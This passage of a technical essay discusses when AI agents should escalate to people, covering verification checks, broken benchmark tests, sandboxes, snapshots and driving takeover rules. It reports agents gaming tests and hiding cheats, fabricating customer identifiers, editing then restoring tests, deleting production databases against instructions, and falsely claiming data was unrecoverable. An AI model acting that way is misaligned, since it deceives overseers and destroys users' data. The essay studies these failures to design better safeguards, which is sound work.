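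A fixed limit also doesn't vary with the stakes. Blocking a harmless search because of an uncertain check wastes a little time, while letting a doubtful refund through could cost much more. In the study, warnings were the least reliable way to use a correct check. When a failed check is too uncertain to justify refusing an expensive action, it may still be a good reason to ask a person first.

### What other systems do after a block

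*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing rules that a harness enforces while an agent works. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) attaches a precondition and a postcondition to each tool. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) uses a second call to the agent's own model to compare each proposed action with the company's policy.

| System | After a failed check | Handover to a person |
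|---|---|---|
| SilentGuard | Repeat the request once, then withhold the result or warn | None, but the user may learn that there is no answer |
| AgentSpec | Stop, run a set action, have the model reconsider, or ask the user | If the rule requires it |
| ToolGate | Rule out the tool or discard its result, then try another route | None |
| The Verifier Tax | Return the reason and let the agent revise its action up to three times in a turn | None |

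Of the four, only AgentSpec has a built-in way to hand a decision to the user. Under one of its example rules, if the agent is about to transfer money to someone who isn't a verified family member, the harness pauses the agent and asks the user to confirm. A developer can also have the model reconsider its plan, but Dip's results suggest that returning the decision to the model is less reliable.

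In a test with risky programming instructions, AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 programs. The researchers, acting as the user, inspected these programs and let the 58 harmless ones run. About one interruption in six was unnecessary, and the share would probably be higher in ordinary work, where few instructions are risky. On household tasks, the rules prevented every hazardous action, but the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules for the kinds of risk in these tests, so unfamiliar risks could be harder to catch.

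ToolGate rejected 29.4% of tool calls on one benchmark, 17.6% because a precondition failed and 11.8% because a postcondition failed. With GPT-5.2, average task success was 57.0% with both checks, 52.5% without preconditions and 46.2% without postconditions. Checking results contributed more to task success than checking whether the agent could make the call. However, a postcondition that tests only the format and range of a result would accept the catalogue's wrong count of 150.

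*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) deals with tools that will carry out any well-formed request, even one that company policy forbids. Checks that read the relevant records before the action prevented these violations and increased task success.

The Verifier Tax is the study Dantas and colleagues describe, in which few tasks ended safely despite a 94% blocking rate. Its results suggest that blocking wasn't the main reason. Even without a verifier, the two small models in the study completed at most 2.6% of tasks safely and correctly. Overall success, safe or not, was 21.3% in runs with no rejections or tool errors, 18.7% in runs with rejections but no tool errors, and 7.7% in runs with both.

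The 94% figure is also hard to reconcile with the other results. With the policy verifier, the larger model completed 21.5% of the shop tasks, but broke a rule in nearly all of those runs. Its usual violation was inventing a customer's details. In one run without a verifier, a customer didn't want to share identifying information, so the agent tried "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. Sah and colleagues suggest having code check that every identifier came from an earlier tool result, but they haven't tested this.

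Blocking an action can lead the agent to ask a useful question if it learns what is missing. In one airline task, the agent tried to change a booking before verifying the passenger. The verifier rejected the action and named the missing step, so the agent asked for the passenger's details and then completed the task safely.

If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the harness ran the last one anyway. This happened in 28 of 1,980 runs, and only one of them succeeded. The verifier had given the same reason each time, so more attempts were unlikely to help. Handing over those 28 runs at the third rejection would have lost at most one success and kept the harness from running a rejected action.

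## When is the check itself wrong?

A harness that blocks an agent for failing a check also enforces the check's mistakes. A check can reject correct work (a false alarm) or accept wrong work (a miss). An agent can also make a check less reliable by changing it or by fitting its work to the test instead of the task. The best evidence on these faults comes from programming, where researchers can regrade the same work with different tests.

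### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 problems from real bug reports. It grades each patch with tests that developers wrote for their own fix and that the agent never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required one particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features the description didn't mention. One problem asked for type information to appear in a diagram, but its tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a correct patch that used another name failed.

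The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. If the other 362 problems were sound, the share for the whole benchmark would be about 16%. But a trigger also acts on failures, and when a capable model failed, the check was often at fault. *The Verification Horizon* reports a similar pattern in training data, where the tasks that a model never solved included many more that were badly specified.

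As the agent improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the check's flags. In the invented example, 7 of the good check's 31 flags were false alarms. If the agent succeeded in 98 of the 100 runs instead of 70, the same check would raise about six false alarms for each failure it caught, more than the four that the refund costs justify.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracts that advice and estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of them broken, and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The estimate also includes some tasks whose tests are too lenient, which the engineers chose as the most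 common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. In 247 of the 480 tasks, the main change was to the grading software or its environment. Some tests had failed because the computer ran out of memory or time. A verifier should return Unknown in such cases, because the failure doesn't show whether the patch is correct.

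Dan and colleagues accepted a corrected description only if a second engineer could use it to write a solution that passed the hidden tests. The engineer worked from the description alone and had not seen the original task or the developers' fix. A shop could test its own checks the same way, by having a colleague who doesn't know the check's rules process a few refunds correctly and seeing whether the check passes them.

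### Tests that accept wrong work

The engineers who repaired SWE-bench Pro mostly dropped tasks with weak tests rather than write new tests for them. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. It succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired benchmark.

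How often faulty patches pass the tests depends on the model searching for them as well as on the tests. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the developers' fix for 22.4% of tasks, and Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%. Both models could see part of the developers' fix, and Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0% when it couldn't. A different patch isn't always wrong, so a more cautious figure is 21.8%, the share of tasks where the difference appeared on an input described in the bug report when part of the fix was visible.

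These attacks show what the tests allow, but not how often agents submit wrong patches in ordinary work. To estimate that, Rajan compared passing patches with the developers' fixes and had models review the differences.

| Source of the passing patches | Patches compared | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith (training data) | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym (training data) | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces (training data) | 384 | 2.3% |
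| DeepSWE (five leading models) | 1,344 | 0.9% |

One of the wrong patches set a cookie for every subdomain of a website, even though the relevant option was supposed to prevent that. The rates are probably too low, because each comparison covered only a few inputs and the reviewers rejected doubtful cases. No person labelled any of the patches.

*TestJack* (2026) audits passing runs by writing new tests for requirements that the work may violate. By Rajan's account, it refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks and 43.5% of those on DeepSWE, far above the 0.9% in the table. The models and runs differed, but much of the gap may come from different definitions of a wrong patch. In Rajan's own comparison, 542 of the 1,344 DeepSWE patches (40%) gave a different result on a stated requirement. Two models agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12. It is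 therefore very uncertain how often these tests miss a wrong patch, and human review of the disputed patches would do the most to settle it.

In customer service, a check of the final state can pass even though the agent broke the rules along the way. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used GPT-5 to judge whether agents that succeeded on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, had also followed company policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, done what they said they would do, and respected the customer's wishes and questions. Depending on the model and domain, the agent violated at least one of these requirements in 27% to 78% of successes. Counting violations as failures lowered GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks from 79% to 58%, and Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16%.

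Cao and colleagues inspected all 131 flagged successes in the airline domain and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the flags. The judge therefore raised few false alarms there, but the inspection doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. The rates also weight every violation equally, so a refund agent that pays the correct 85 but misquotes the returns policy would count the same as one that skips the identity check. Unlike in false success, the final state is right in both cases, so querying the payments table would catch neither violation.

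### Agents that work to the test

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far visible tests overstate the quality of an agent's work. Agents built 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The tests they could see covered one feature at a time, and a hidden set combined the same features, as a real user would. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

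$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

Nearly all agents passed almost all of the visible tests. With Claude Code, the pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on hidden tests than on visible ones under each of three strategies for revising the code. This gap was smaller for stronger models and tended to grow with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$).

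Zhao and colleagues call this gap "reward hacking", which is too strong a term for some of it. They found deliberate shortcuts, but a gap also appears when an agent honestly builds each feature and fails to make the features work together. A help request triggered by failures in the visible tests won't happen in either case, because those tests pass.

ImpossibleBench, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, isolates deliberate gaming better. It changes programming tasks so that a model can pass the visible tests only by violating the instructions, which makes any pass a cheat. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three models on one part of this benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%, so the rate didn't simply rise or fall with model strength.

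An agent that finds a test at odds with its instructions should ask which one is right. A faulty check of the first kind provoked every cheat, and each time the agent should have asked for help instead. A harness that counts failed attempts wouldn't have caught these cases. In 16 of the 55 cheats that Ghosh analysed, the agent fitted its code to the test before running any tests, and the number of failures in a row predicted cheating no better than chance (AUROC 0.52).

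A short instruction worked much better. On the same 60 tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times with the ordinary prompt, six times when the prompt also said the session was recorded, and once when it included a rule against fitting code to the tests. The share of ordinary tasks it solved hardly changed. Requesting a final report also helped. When Ghosh did this, the agent disclosed the cheat in all 55 cases. Without such a request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats. The harness could request a report after every pass and send any disclosure to a person. This may work less well elsewhere, because the tasks were small and the request invited the agent to mention anything the user should know.

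How evaluators treat suspicious passes can greatly change a result. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
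|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. All three come from the same evaluation, and a developer who saw only whether the tests passed would get the last one.

### Why a check loses value when agents optimise against it

Suppose the agent in the invented example sees the results of the good check and revises its work until every run passes. The check had flagged 24 of the 30 failures. If the agent truly repairs $r$ of those 24 and only gets the others to pass, $30 - r$ wrong runs remain. Nothing is flagged, so the agent never asks, and the total cost is

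$$10 \times (30 - r).$$

With $r = 12$, the cost is 180, compared with 122 when each flag led to a question, and the chance that a passing run is right falls from 91% to 82%. Revising is better than asking only if the agent repairs at least 18 of the 24.

Even if the agent honestly repairs all 24 detected failures, the six that the check couldn't detect remain. The outcome is much better, at a cost of 60, but the check can no longer separate good runs from bad ones, so catching the last six requires a different signal. More revision doesn't necessarily help. In SpecBench, the gap between visible and hidden tests persisted as agents took more steps, and it grew in several settings.

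Training a model on a check can make the check less reliable across many tasks, because the model learns what it tends to miss. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team argues that no fixed check stays reliable as a model improves, so developers have to keep changing it. The paper's results suggest that this can work. After the team filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored the agent's behaviour, the share of tasks solved by illegitimate means fell from 28.6% to 0.6% on three versions of SWE-bench, and the share solved properly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

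### How to keep a check useful

A developer can keep some tests hidden from the agent and use them only to decide when to hand the task to a person. If the agent sees the results and tries again, it can start to fit its work to those tests too, so a task that fails a hidden test should go to a person. Good hidden tests are also hard to write. When Rajan had a model write tests to catch known wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result also rejected the developers' correct fix. A benchmark can discard such tests because it has a correct fix to run them on, but a live task usually doesn't have one. *TestJack* also points out that a test written from the instructions alone may expect the wrong result, while one based on a known solution may reject other valid solutions.

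A record that the agent can't edit protects against tampering. Ghosh's harness stored a signed log of every tool call where the agent couldn't reach it, and ran the tests on a copy of the work after the agent had stopped. The log showed three runs in which the agent changed a test and then restored it, which left no trace in the final files. But fixed rules applied to such records caught only 27 of the 55 cheats. A model judge caught all 55, even when it read only the agent's final report, but it also flagged five of 202 honest passes. Ghosh concludes that a judge should read the record rather than be replaced by it. Neither the log nor the clean copy helps if the agent makes an honest mistake that the tests don't cover.

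A second check helps only if it catches failures the first one misses. Suppose the second check is as accurate as the good one and their errors are independent. Together, they miss 4% of failures instead of 20% and flag 19% of successes instead of 10%. The cost for 100 runs falls from 122 to about 96, not counting the cost of running the second check. If both tests were based on the same misreading of a policy, the cost would stay at 122. Asking a model to judge the work is a weak substitute for running a second test. In Rajan's study, a model judge endorsed tests as able to catch a wrong patch. Running the tests could settle 42 of these endorsements, and 16 of the 42 were wrong, even after a filter had removed tests that rejected the correct fix.

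Finally, people can review a random sample of passes, which trigger no alarm. If they review $n$ passes and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about $3/n$. When an error is 50 times as bad as a question, the cost rule requires a 98% chance of success, so the reviewers would need about 150 passes without an error. Dan's engineers needed two hours per task, so this would take 300 hours, and a new model or a change to the check would make the result out of date. Checking a refund takes far less time than checking a software patch, so a shop could repeat the review regularly and sample large refunds more heavily.

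## Can sandboxes, dry runs and simulators stand in for a check?

A rehearsal is meant to combine the early timing of a precondition check with the direct evidence of a postcondition check. The harness runs the action where it can do no harm, or in a form it can undo, and uses the outcome to decide whether to go ahead or ask a person. Developers have four main ways to do this.

| Technique | What happens | What it can reveal |
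|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The action really runs, but on an isolated copy of the files or data | Its actual effect on the copy, including errors and side effects |
| Dry run | The system lists the changes it would make | The planned changes, if the system's records are right |
| Simulator | Software or a language model predicts the tool's response | What such an action usually does |
| Reversible transaction or snapshot | The action runs, and someone inspects the result before making it final or undoing it | Its actual effect on the current data |

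Sandboxes, dry runs and simulators show an action's effect, but somebody still has to compare that effect with the right one, so none of them is a check on its own.

### Rehearsing a database migration

A *migration* is a change to the structure of a database, such as a new table or column. Suppose a coding agent has to move the shop's 20,000 refunds into a new table that requires an order number for every refund. Its script copies each refund that has an order number, then deletes the old table. A rehearsal could go like this:

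1. The harness copies the live database to a machine that has no password for the live system and no network route to it.
2. It records the number of refunds (20,000), their total value (1,240,000) and their identifiers.
3. It runs the agent's script on the copy.
4. It takes the same measurements again and finds 19,400 refunds worth 1,204,000.
5. It compares the differences with limits that a developer set beforehand. Here the limits are zero, because moving refunds shouldn't lose any.
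6. Since 600 refunds are missing, it stops and shows a person which ones.

If nothing had gone missing, the harness would back up the live database, run the same script there and repeat the measurements before making the change final.

The person who looks at the 600 missing refunds might notice that they all came from telephone orders, which never had order numbers. The agent could have described the same script as safe, because the model that wrote the script would also write the description and would repeat its mistaken assumption that every refund has an order number. The list of missing refunds comes from running the script, so it doesn't depend on that assumption. The person also doesn't need to read the code to see that the shop must keep its telephone refunds.

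The harness has to produce the comparison, though, because the agent may count only refunds with order numbers, both before and after, and find no difference. Row counts can also miss errors that comparing identifiers would catch. For example, a script that loses 600 refunds and duplicates 600 others leaves the total unchanged. A migration meant to delete records needs a different limit, such as at most 150 accounts, all marked as tests.

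Commercial tools contain parts of this procedure. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes version 8 of Prisma, a database tool made by Madden's company. Each migration step has a precheck and a postcheck, which can confirm, for example, that a column is missing before the step and present after it. The company has also announced a service that will copy a production database, run the migration on the copy and report whether it succeeded.

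Madden's claim that developers will then know "with certainty" whether a migration is safe is too strong. The refund script would run without an error and create the right table. Prisma would label the deletion of the old table as destructive, which could trigger a review, but the label would be the same whether the new table held every refund or none.

### A dry run with a missing record

Terraform is a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases. Its `plan` command is a dry run that compares the setup a developer wants with a *state file*, a record of what already exists. In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code run Terraform on a new computer while the state file was still on the old one. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev reports that Terraform therefore treated everything as new and began to create duplicates. Grigorev stopped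 the agent after seeing a long list of new resources that made no sense.

Later that evening, the agent proposed deleting the duplicates with Terraform's `destroy` command because that would be "cleaner and simpler". This sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let the agent run the command. But the agent had meanwhile unpacked the old state file, which listed a live platform for online courses. The command deleted the platform, its database and the database's snapshots. Amazon, the cloud provider, found a hidden snapshot and restored the data about 24 hours later.

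This is only one case, but Grigorev reacted differently to two kinds of evidence within an hour or so. The dry run's list of effects prompted a question, even though the dry run lacked its most important input, but the agent's explanation did not. A list of what `destroy` was about to delete would have included the live database. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands personally.

Approval should also cover only what the person has seen. In Prisma 8, a developer who accepts destructive changes permits only the ones listed in the current plan. With an older option, the developer accepted any data loss the command turned out to cause.

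### How accurate are simulators?

A dry run reads the system's own records, while a simulator may read none. In *PhGPO* (2026), a paper on training agents to plan their tool use, a language model simulates the tools. It receives the tool's description, the arguments, the user's request and the recent calls, and writes a short, realistic response. This is convenient for training because it has no side effects. But a model that simulated the refund migration without the shop's records couldn't reveal that 600 of the refunds have no order number. Its prediction also isn't an external check, because it comes from a model.

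For agents that use websites, the simulator is a *world model* that predicts the next page. The one in *DynaWeb* (2026) describes in words what an action will change, then applies the description to the current page. These descriptions can be vague. In an example from *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026), the agent is about to click a link to a project's files, and the model predicts that the page will show the files and that the address "will likely update". Such a prediction may help an agent choose between two links, but it wouldn't reveal that the agent is logged in to the wrong account.

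Errors also accumulate when a simulator predicts several steps in a row. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a ten-step preview is entirely right only about 60% of the time.

The 95% figure is invented, and research on tool simulators doesn't offer a good replacement. *Seer* (2026) compares predicted search results and web pages with the real ones, but only qualitatively, and doesn't estimate average accuracy. Its simulator receives only the tool call and an instruction for that tool, not the conversation that led to the call.

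*MCP-Persona* (2026) quantitatively compares simulated tools for personal apps with the real ones. The researchers worked out the state before each real call and loaded it into the simulator, so both started from the same point. Their simulated tools, written as ordinary code, scored about three times as high as a baseline simulator on two measures of text similarity. The baseline gave generic errors where the real server gave specific codes. An agent using it could practise the wrong response, since some codes call for a retry and others for a person's help.

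A simulator's predicted response can match the real one in every word but give a different refund amount, so high text similarity doesn't guarantee accuracy. Before using a simulator to decide when an agent should ask for help, a developer would need to run it on past calls and count how often its predictions would have led to the wrong decision.

### Does an accurate preview help?

A sandbox can avoid most prediction errors by running the real software. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted and real previews of an agent's actions on 360 desktop tasks, each with a tutorial. At every step, a model proposed three actions and then picked one. In some runs, it saw a preview of where each action would lead before it picked. The preview was either a text prediction or a series of real screenshots, which the researchers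 obtained by saving the virtual machine, carrying out the steps and resetting the machine.

The real previews were nearly exact. Fewer than 1% of the states in completed tasks differed from the preview, mostly because web page elements such as colours or advertisements had changed. In a benchmark, no colleagues or customers are changing the data, so previews would probably be less accurate in a busy shop.

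The table shows the share of tasks completed within 50 steps, with previews that looked three steps ahead.

| Model | No preview | Text prediction | Real screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.8% | 39.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 57.4% | 52.3% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.0% | 71.4% | 72.3% |

Even nearly perfect previews raised success by only 0.6 to 1.3 points, about as much as results vary between repeated runs. Text predictions lowered success for two of the three models. Wrong predictions may have misled the judge, but a text description also contains less information than a screenshot, so the gap between the two kinds of preview doesn't measure how often the predictions were wrong.

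Previews did help when the agents had no tutorial, perhaps because the judge then had little other information. Nguyen and colleagues found that when the agents had a tutorial, the main obstacle was that the judge failed to recognise progress and success, even when it was shown what would really happen. They tested how an agent chooses its next action, not when it asks for help. Still, the result is a reason to end a rehearsal with a calculated comparison, like the count of missing refunds, instead of asking a model whether the outcome looks right.

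### What can a snapshot undo?

For some losses, being able to undo the action is enough, and no preview is needed. In July 2025, a user reported that Google's coding assistant had permanently deleted his files after misinterpreting a sequence of commands, according to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page. A snapshot of the folder would have let him restore them.

A snapshot has to include everything the action can change. *TideSand* (2026) saves the sandbox's running processes as well as its files. It takes the snapshot when the agent requests its next step from the model, before the tool call. TideSand is designed to relieve overloaded computers by stopping some calls and running them again later, but the same mechanism could undo a mistake.

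Snapshots can add little to an agent's running time. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that takes one after every tool call, which is also where a person would approve or reject the agent's work. In a replay of nine system-administration tasks, this added 1% to the running time, compared with 20% for full snapshots. On 16 tasks that involved building and configuring software, it added less than 3%, compared with 59%. These are small samples, and most of the system-administration tasks involved few changes to files. An earlier system, in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025), added 14.5%, or 1.8 seconds per operation. For most office work, a delay of that size is worth accepting to avoid a day without a database.

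The ability to undo an action also changes when the agent should ask. Suppose a check detects a failed action with probability $d$, and undoing the action and handing the case to a person costs $U$ in total. If the check misses the failure, the full loss $L$ remains. Ignoring false alarms and the cost of the snapshot, the agent should ask before acting when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{dU + (1-d)L}.$$

With $L = 10$, $c = 2$ and $U = 3$, the threshold is 0.8 if the check detects no failures, 0.69 if it detects half of them and 0.55 if it detects 80%. Snapshots therefore let the agent act alone more often, but only if a check finds mistakes, such as a wrong refund, while someone can still undo them.

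### What the copy leaves out

A snapshot can only restore what it contains. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* points out that restoring files can't "un-send" a web request. If an agent has started a cloud server, the harness has to send another request to shut it down, so it needs a way to reverse every action it permits. Some actions can't be reversed. If a shop's agent emails a customer by mistake, the shop can send a correction, but the customer will already have read the first email.

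One solution is to delay such actions. *Cordon* (2026) groups changes to local data with pending outside effects, then either commits them all or rolls them all back. An email to the customer would wait until the refund passed its check. But delaying a request limits what the rehearsal can reveal, because a payment service can't reject a request it hasn't received. A test version of the service could respond, but its response wouldn't show whether the customer's real bank account was still open.

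Live data can also change after the harness makes its copy. If it copies the refunds at 2 a.m. and runs the migration at noon, staff may have added more telephone refunds in between. Prisma 8 won't run a migration if the database isn't at the exact version the migration starts from. This catches changes to the structure, but not new rows in the same structure. The harness should repeat the counts inside the live transaction, before committing the change.

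Other users can make a rehearsal less realistic and an undo more harmful. When an agent tests a migration on a copy of a shop's database, no customers request refunds halfway through. If the shop later restores a snapshot from an hour ago, it also deletes an hour of real orders. The programming platform Replit has a rollback feature that discards all changes made after a checkpoint, including database changes, according to documentation quoted by The Stack. This is convenient while one developer builds an app, but it could do a lot of harm once the app has customers.

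### When a rehearsal reaches live data

A dry run is dangerous if it can reach the live system. In July 2026, a developer was using Claude Opus 5 to repair the database of a personal project. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the agent ran a Prisma command that compares versions of a database, but gave it the address of the live database instead of a disposable copy. Earlier versions of Prisma used such a copy, called a *shadow database*, to plan migrations, and Madden notes that the software wiped it at the start of every run without asking. The command deleted all 22 tables, though the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

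A harness that let planning commands run without approval would have allowed this one. It would be safer to check the target rather than the type of command, by having software outside the model confirm that the address belongs to a disposable copy before a command can run without approval.

Permissions matter for the same reason. In April 2026, an agent was working for the software company PocketOS in a *staging environment*, a separate version of the system for tests. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent deleted a live storage volume using an access token with much broader permissions than the token's purpose required. The backups were on the same volume, so PocketOS lost them too and couldn't fully recover the last few months of data. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes a message in which the agent wrote that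 it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The agent's explanation of its mistake may be wrong, but the token's permissions are enough to explain how work in a test environment could destroy live data.

In July 2025, SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's agent and hadn't realised that the development and live versions shared one database. The agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Replit responded by giving the two versions separate databases and limiting the agent to the development one by default.

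The agent also told SaaStr that the data could not be recovered, but SaaStr got it back. An agent's statement about whether its work can be undone therefore needs checking as much as its statement that the work succeeded. Grigorev's new setup tests recovery every night by creating a fresh database from the latest backup and running a simple query to confirm that the database works. Comparing its row count with the live database's would make the test stronger, because a backup missing half of its records can still answer a query.

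## What do takeover requests in automated driving show?

Because a car can't undo a collision, regulators have had to specify when an automated car must hand control to its driver and what it must do if the driver doesn't respond. Software agents often have more room for error because they can test an action on a copy first or reverse it afterwards.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to step in at any moment, even without a warning. At level 3, the system also monitors the road, and the driver can do something else until the car issues a *takeover request*. Slides from the ITU (2021), the UN's telecommunications agency, call this driver a "fallback-ready user". A level 4 system may also request a takeover, but it must be able to reach a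 safe state without one. Takeover requests matter most at level 3 because the car depends on a person who may not be watching the road.

### What makes the car ask

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-like roads, where there are no pedestrians or cyclists and a barrier separates the two directions. The 2023 version allows speeds up to 130 km/h, compared with 60 km/h in the original. The regulation calls a takeover request a *transition demand* and requires the car to record the reason for each one. Manufacturers choose the sensors, so the last column of the table shows typical ways to detect each reason.

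| Reason | Example | Typical means of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Planned event | The motorway exit is coming up | Position and route |
| Unplanned event | Roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings | The car's view of the road |
| System failure | A sensor stops working | Continuous self-check |
| Driver absent or unbuckled | The driver leaves the seat for over a second | Seat and belt sensors |
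| Driver unavailable | The driver's eyes stay closed | Camera facing the driver |
| Driver input | The driver brakes, accelerates or indicates | Pedals and indicator |

Low confidence isn't on the list. The regulation doesn't use the term "external check", but most of these reasons fit the definition. A belt sensor, for example, gives the same result whatever the driving software's output about the road. Unplanned events are the exception, because the car has to recognise roadworks or missing markings with the same perception software it uses to drive. A manufacturer may well use a confidence score for this. If the software misclassifies a crack in the road as a lane marking, it may not issue a demand.

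The car also has to check that the driver can respond. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it treats the driver as unavailable, it gives a warning and issues a transition demand within 15 seconds. The system therefore can't keep driving for long without someone to hand over to, even if nothing is wrong with the road or the car.

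### From the request to a standstill

The regulation sets out the following sequence:

1. The car issues the demand. For an unplanned event or a failure, it must do so as soon as it detects the problem. For a planned event, it must do so early enough to stop before the event if the driver does nothing.
2. The car shows a visual warning, adds a sound or vibration, and stops any film or other activity on its built-in screens. It keeps driving in the meantime.
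3. Within 4 seconds, the car makes the warning stronger and includes a vibration or another signal the driver can feel.
4. If the driver takes hold of the wheel and the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze, the system switches off.
5. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, at the earliest 10 seconds after the demand started. It turns on its hazard lights, brakes at no more than about 4 m/s² and stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane.
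6. The car then stays where it is. The driver has to restart it before using the system again.

After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once. If a collision is imminent, it must brake hard or swerve without waiting for the driver.

These limits determine how far ahead the car has to ask. At speed $v$, with 10 seconds of waiting and then braking at rate $a$, it needs a distance of

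$$d = 10v + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the car travels 361 metres while waiting and 163 metres while braking, about 520 metres in total. It can anticipate a motorway exit that far ahead because the exit is on its map. But at this speed, the regulation only requires the car to detect objects 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in about 4 seconds. The car therefore has to deal with a stationary obstacle by itself, and braking at 5 m/s² would stop it in 130 metres. A takeover request is useful only for problems that the car can foresee or can handle safely until the driver responds.

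Amendments up to June 2025 dealt with matters such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). The amendments' summaries don't mention the handover times. In September 2026, a UN working party approved further changes on safety management and on systems that work in several countries. These changes will go to a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026).

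The UN has also adopted broader rules, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The rules distinguish systems that need a fallback user from those that don't, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. A system that needs a fallback user must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control, and if nobody responds, it must bring the car to a safe state. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring in use. That makes it more important to know how people respond to takeover requests in practice.

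### How quickly and how well do drivers take over?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. Takeover time was defined as the time from a request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean was 2.72 seconds, but group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

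The table shows how takeover time changed between conditions in the same study, averaged over the studies that made each comparison.

| Comparison | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A request instead of none | −0.58 s |

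The effect of a handheld device on takeover time may be smaller than it looks here. It was about 0.6 seconds in a statistical model that held other conditions constant. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers need more time to move their arms back to the controls than to notice and understand the request. Mentally demanding tasks that left the hands and eyes free had no clear effect on takeover time, though they may have affected how well people drove afterwards.

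A longer takeover isn't necessarily worse. Drivers with more time often check their mirrors and adjust their position first, while some with very little time have braked or steered dangerously hard. Liang's 2025 review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, credits the 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues with finding that more time leads to slower but better takeovers. However, Zhang and colleagues measured only how long takeovers took. Their evidence for better control comes from other work, including an earlier review of eleven studies.

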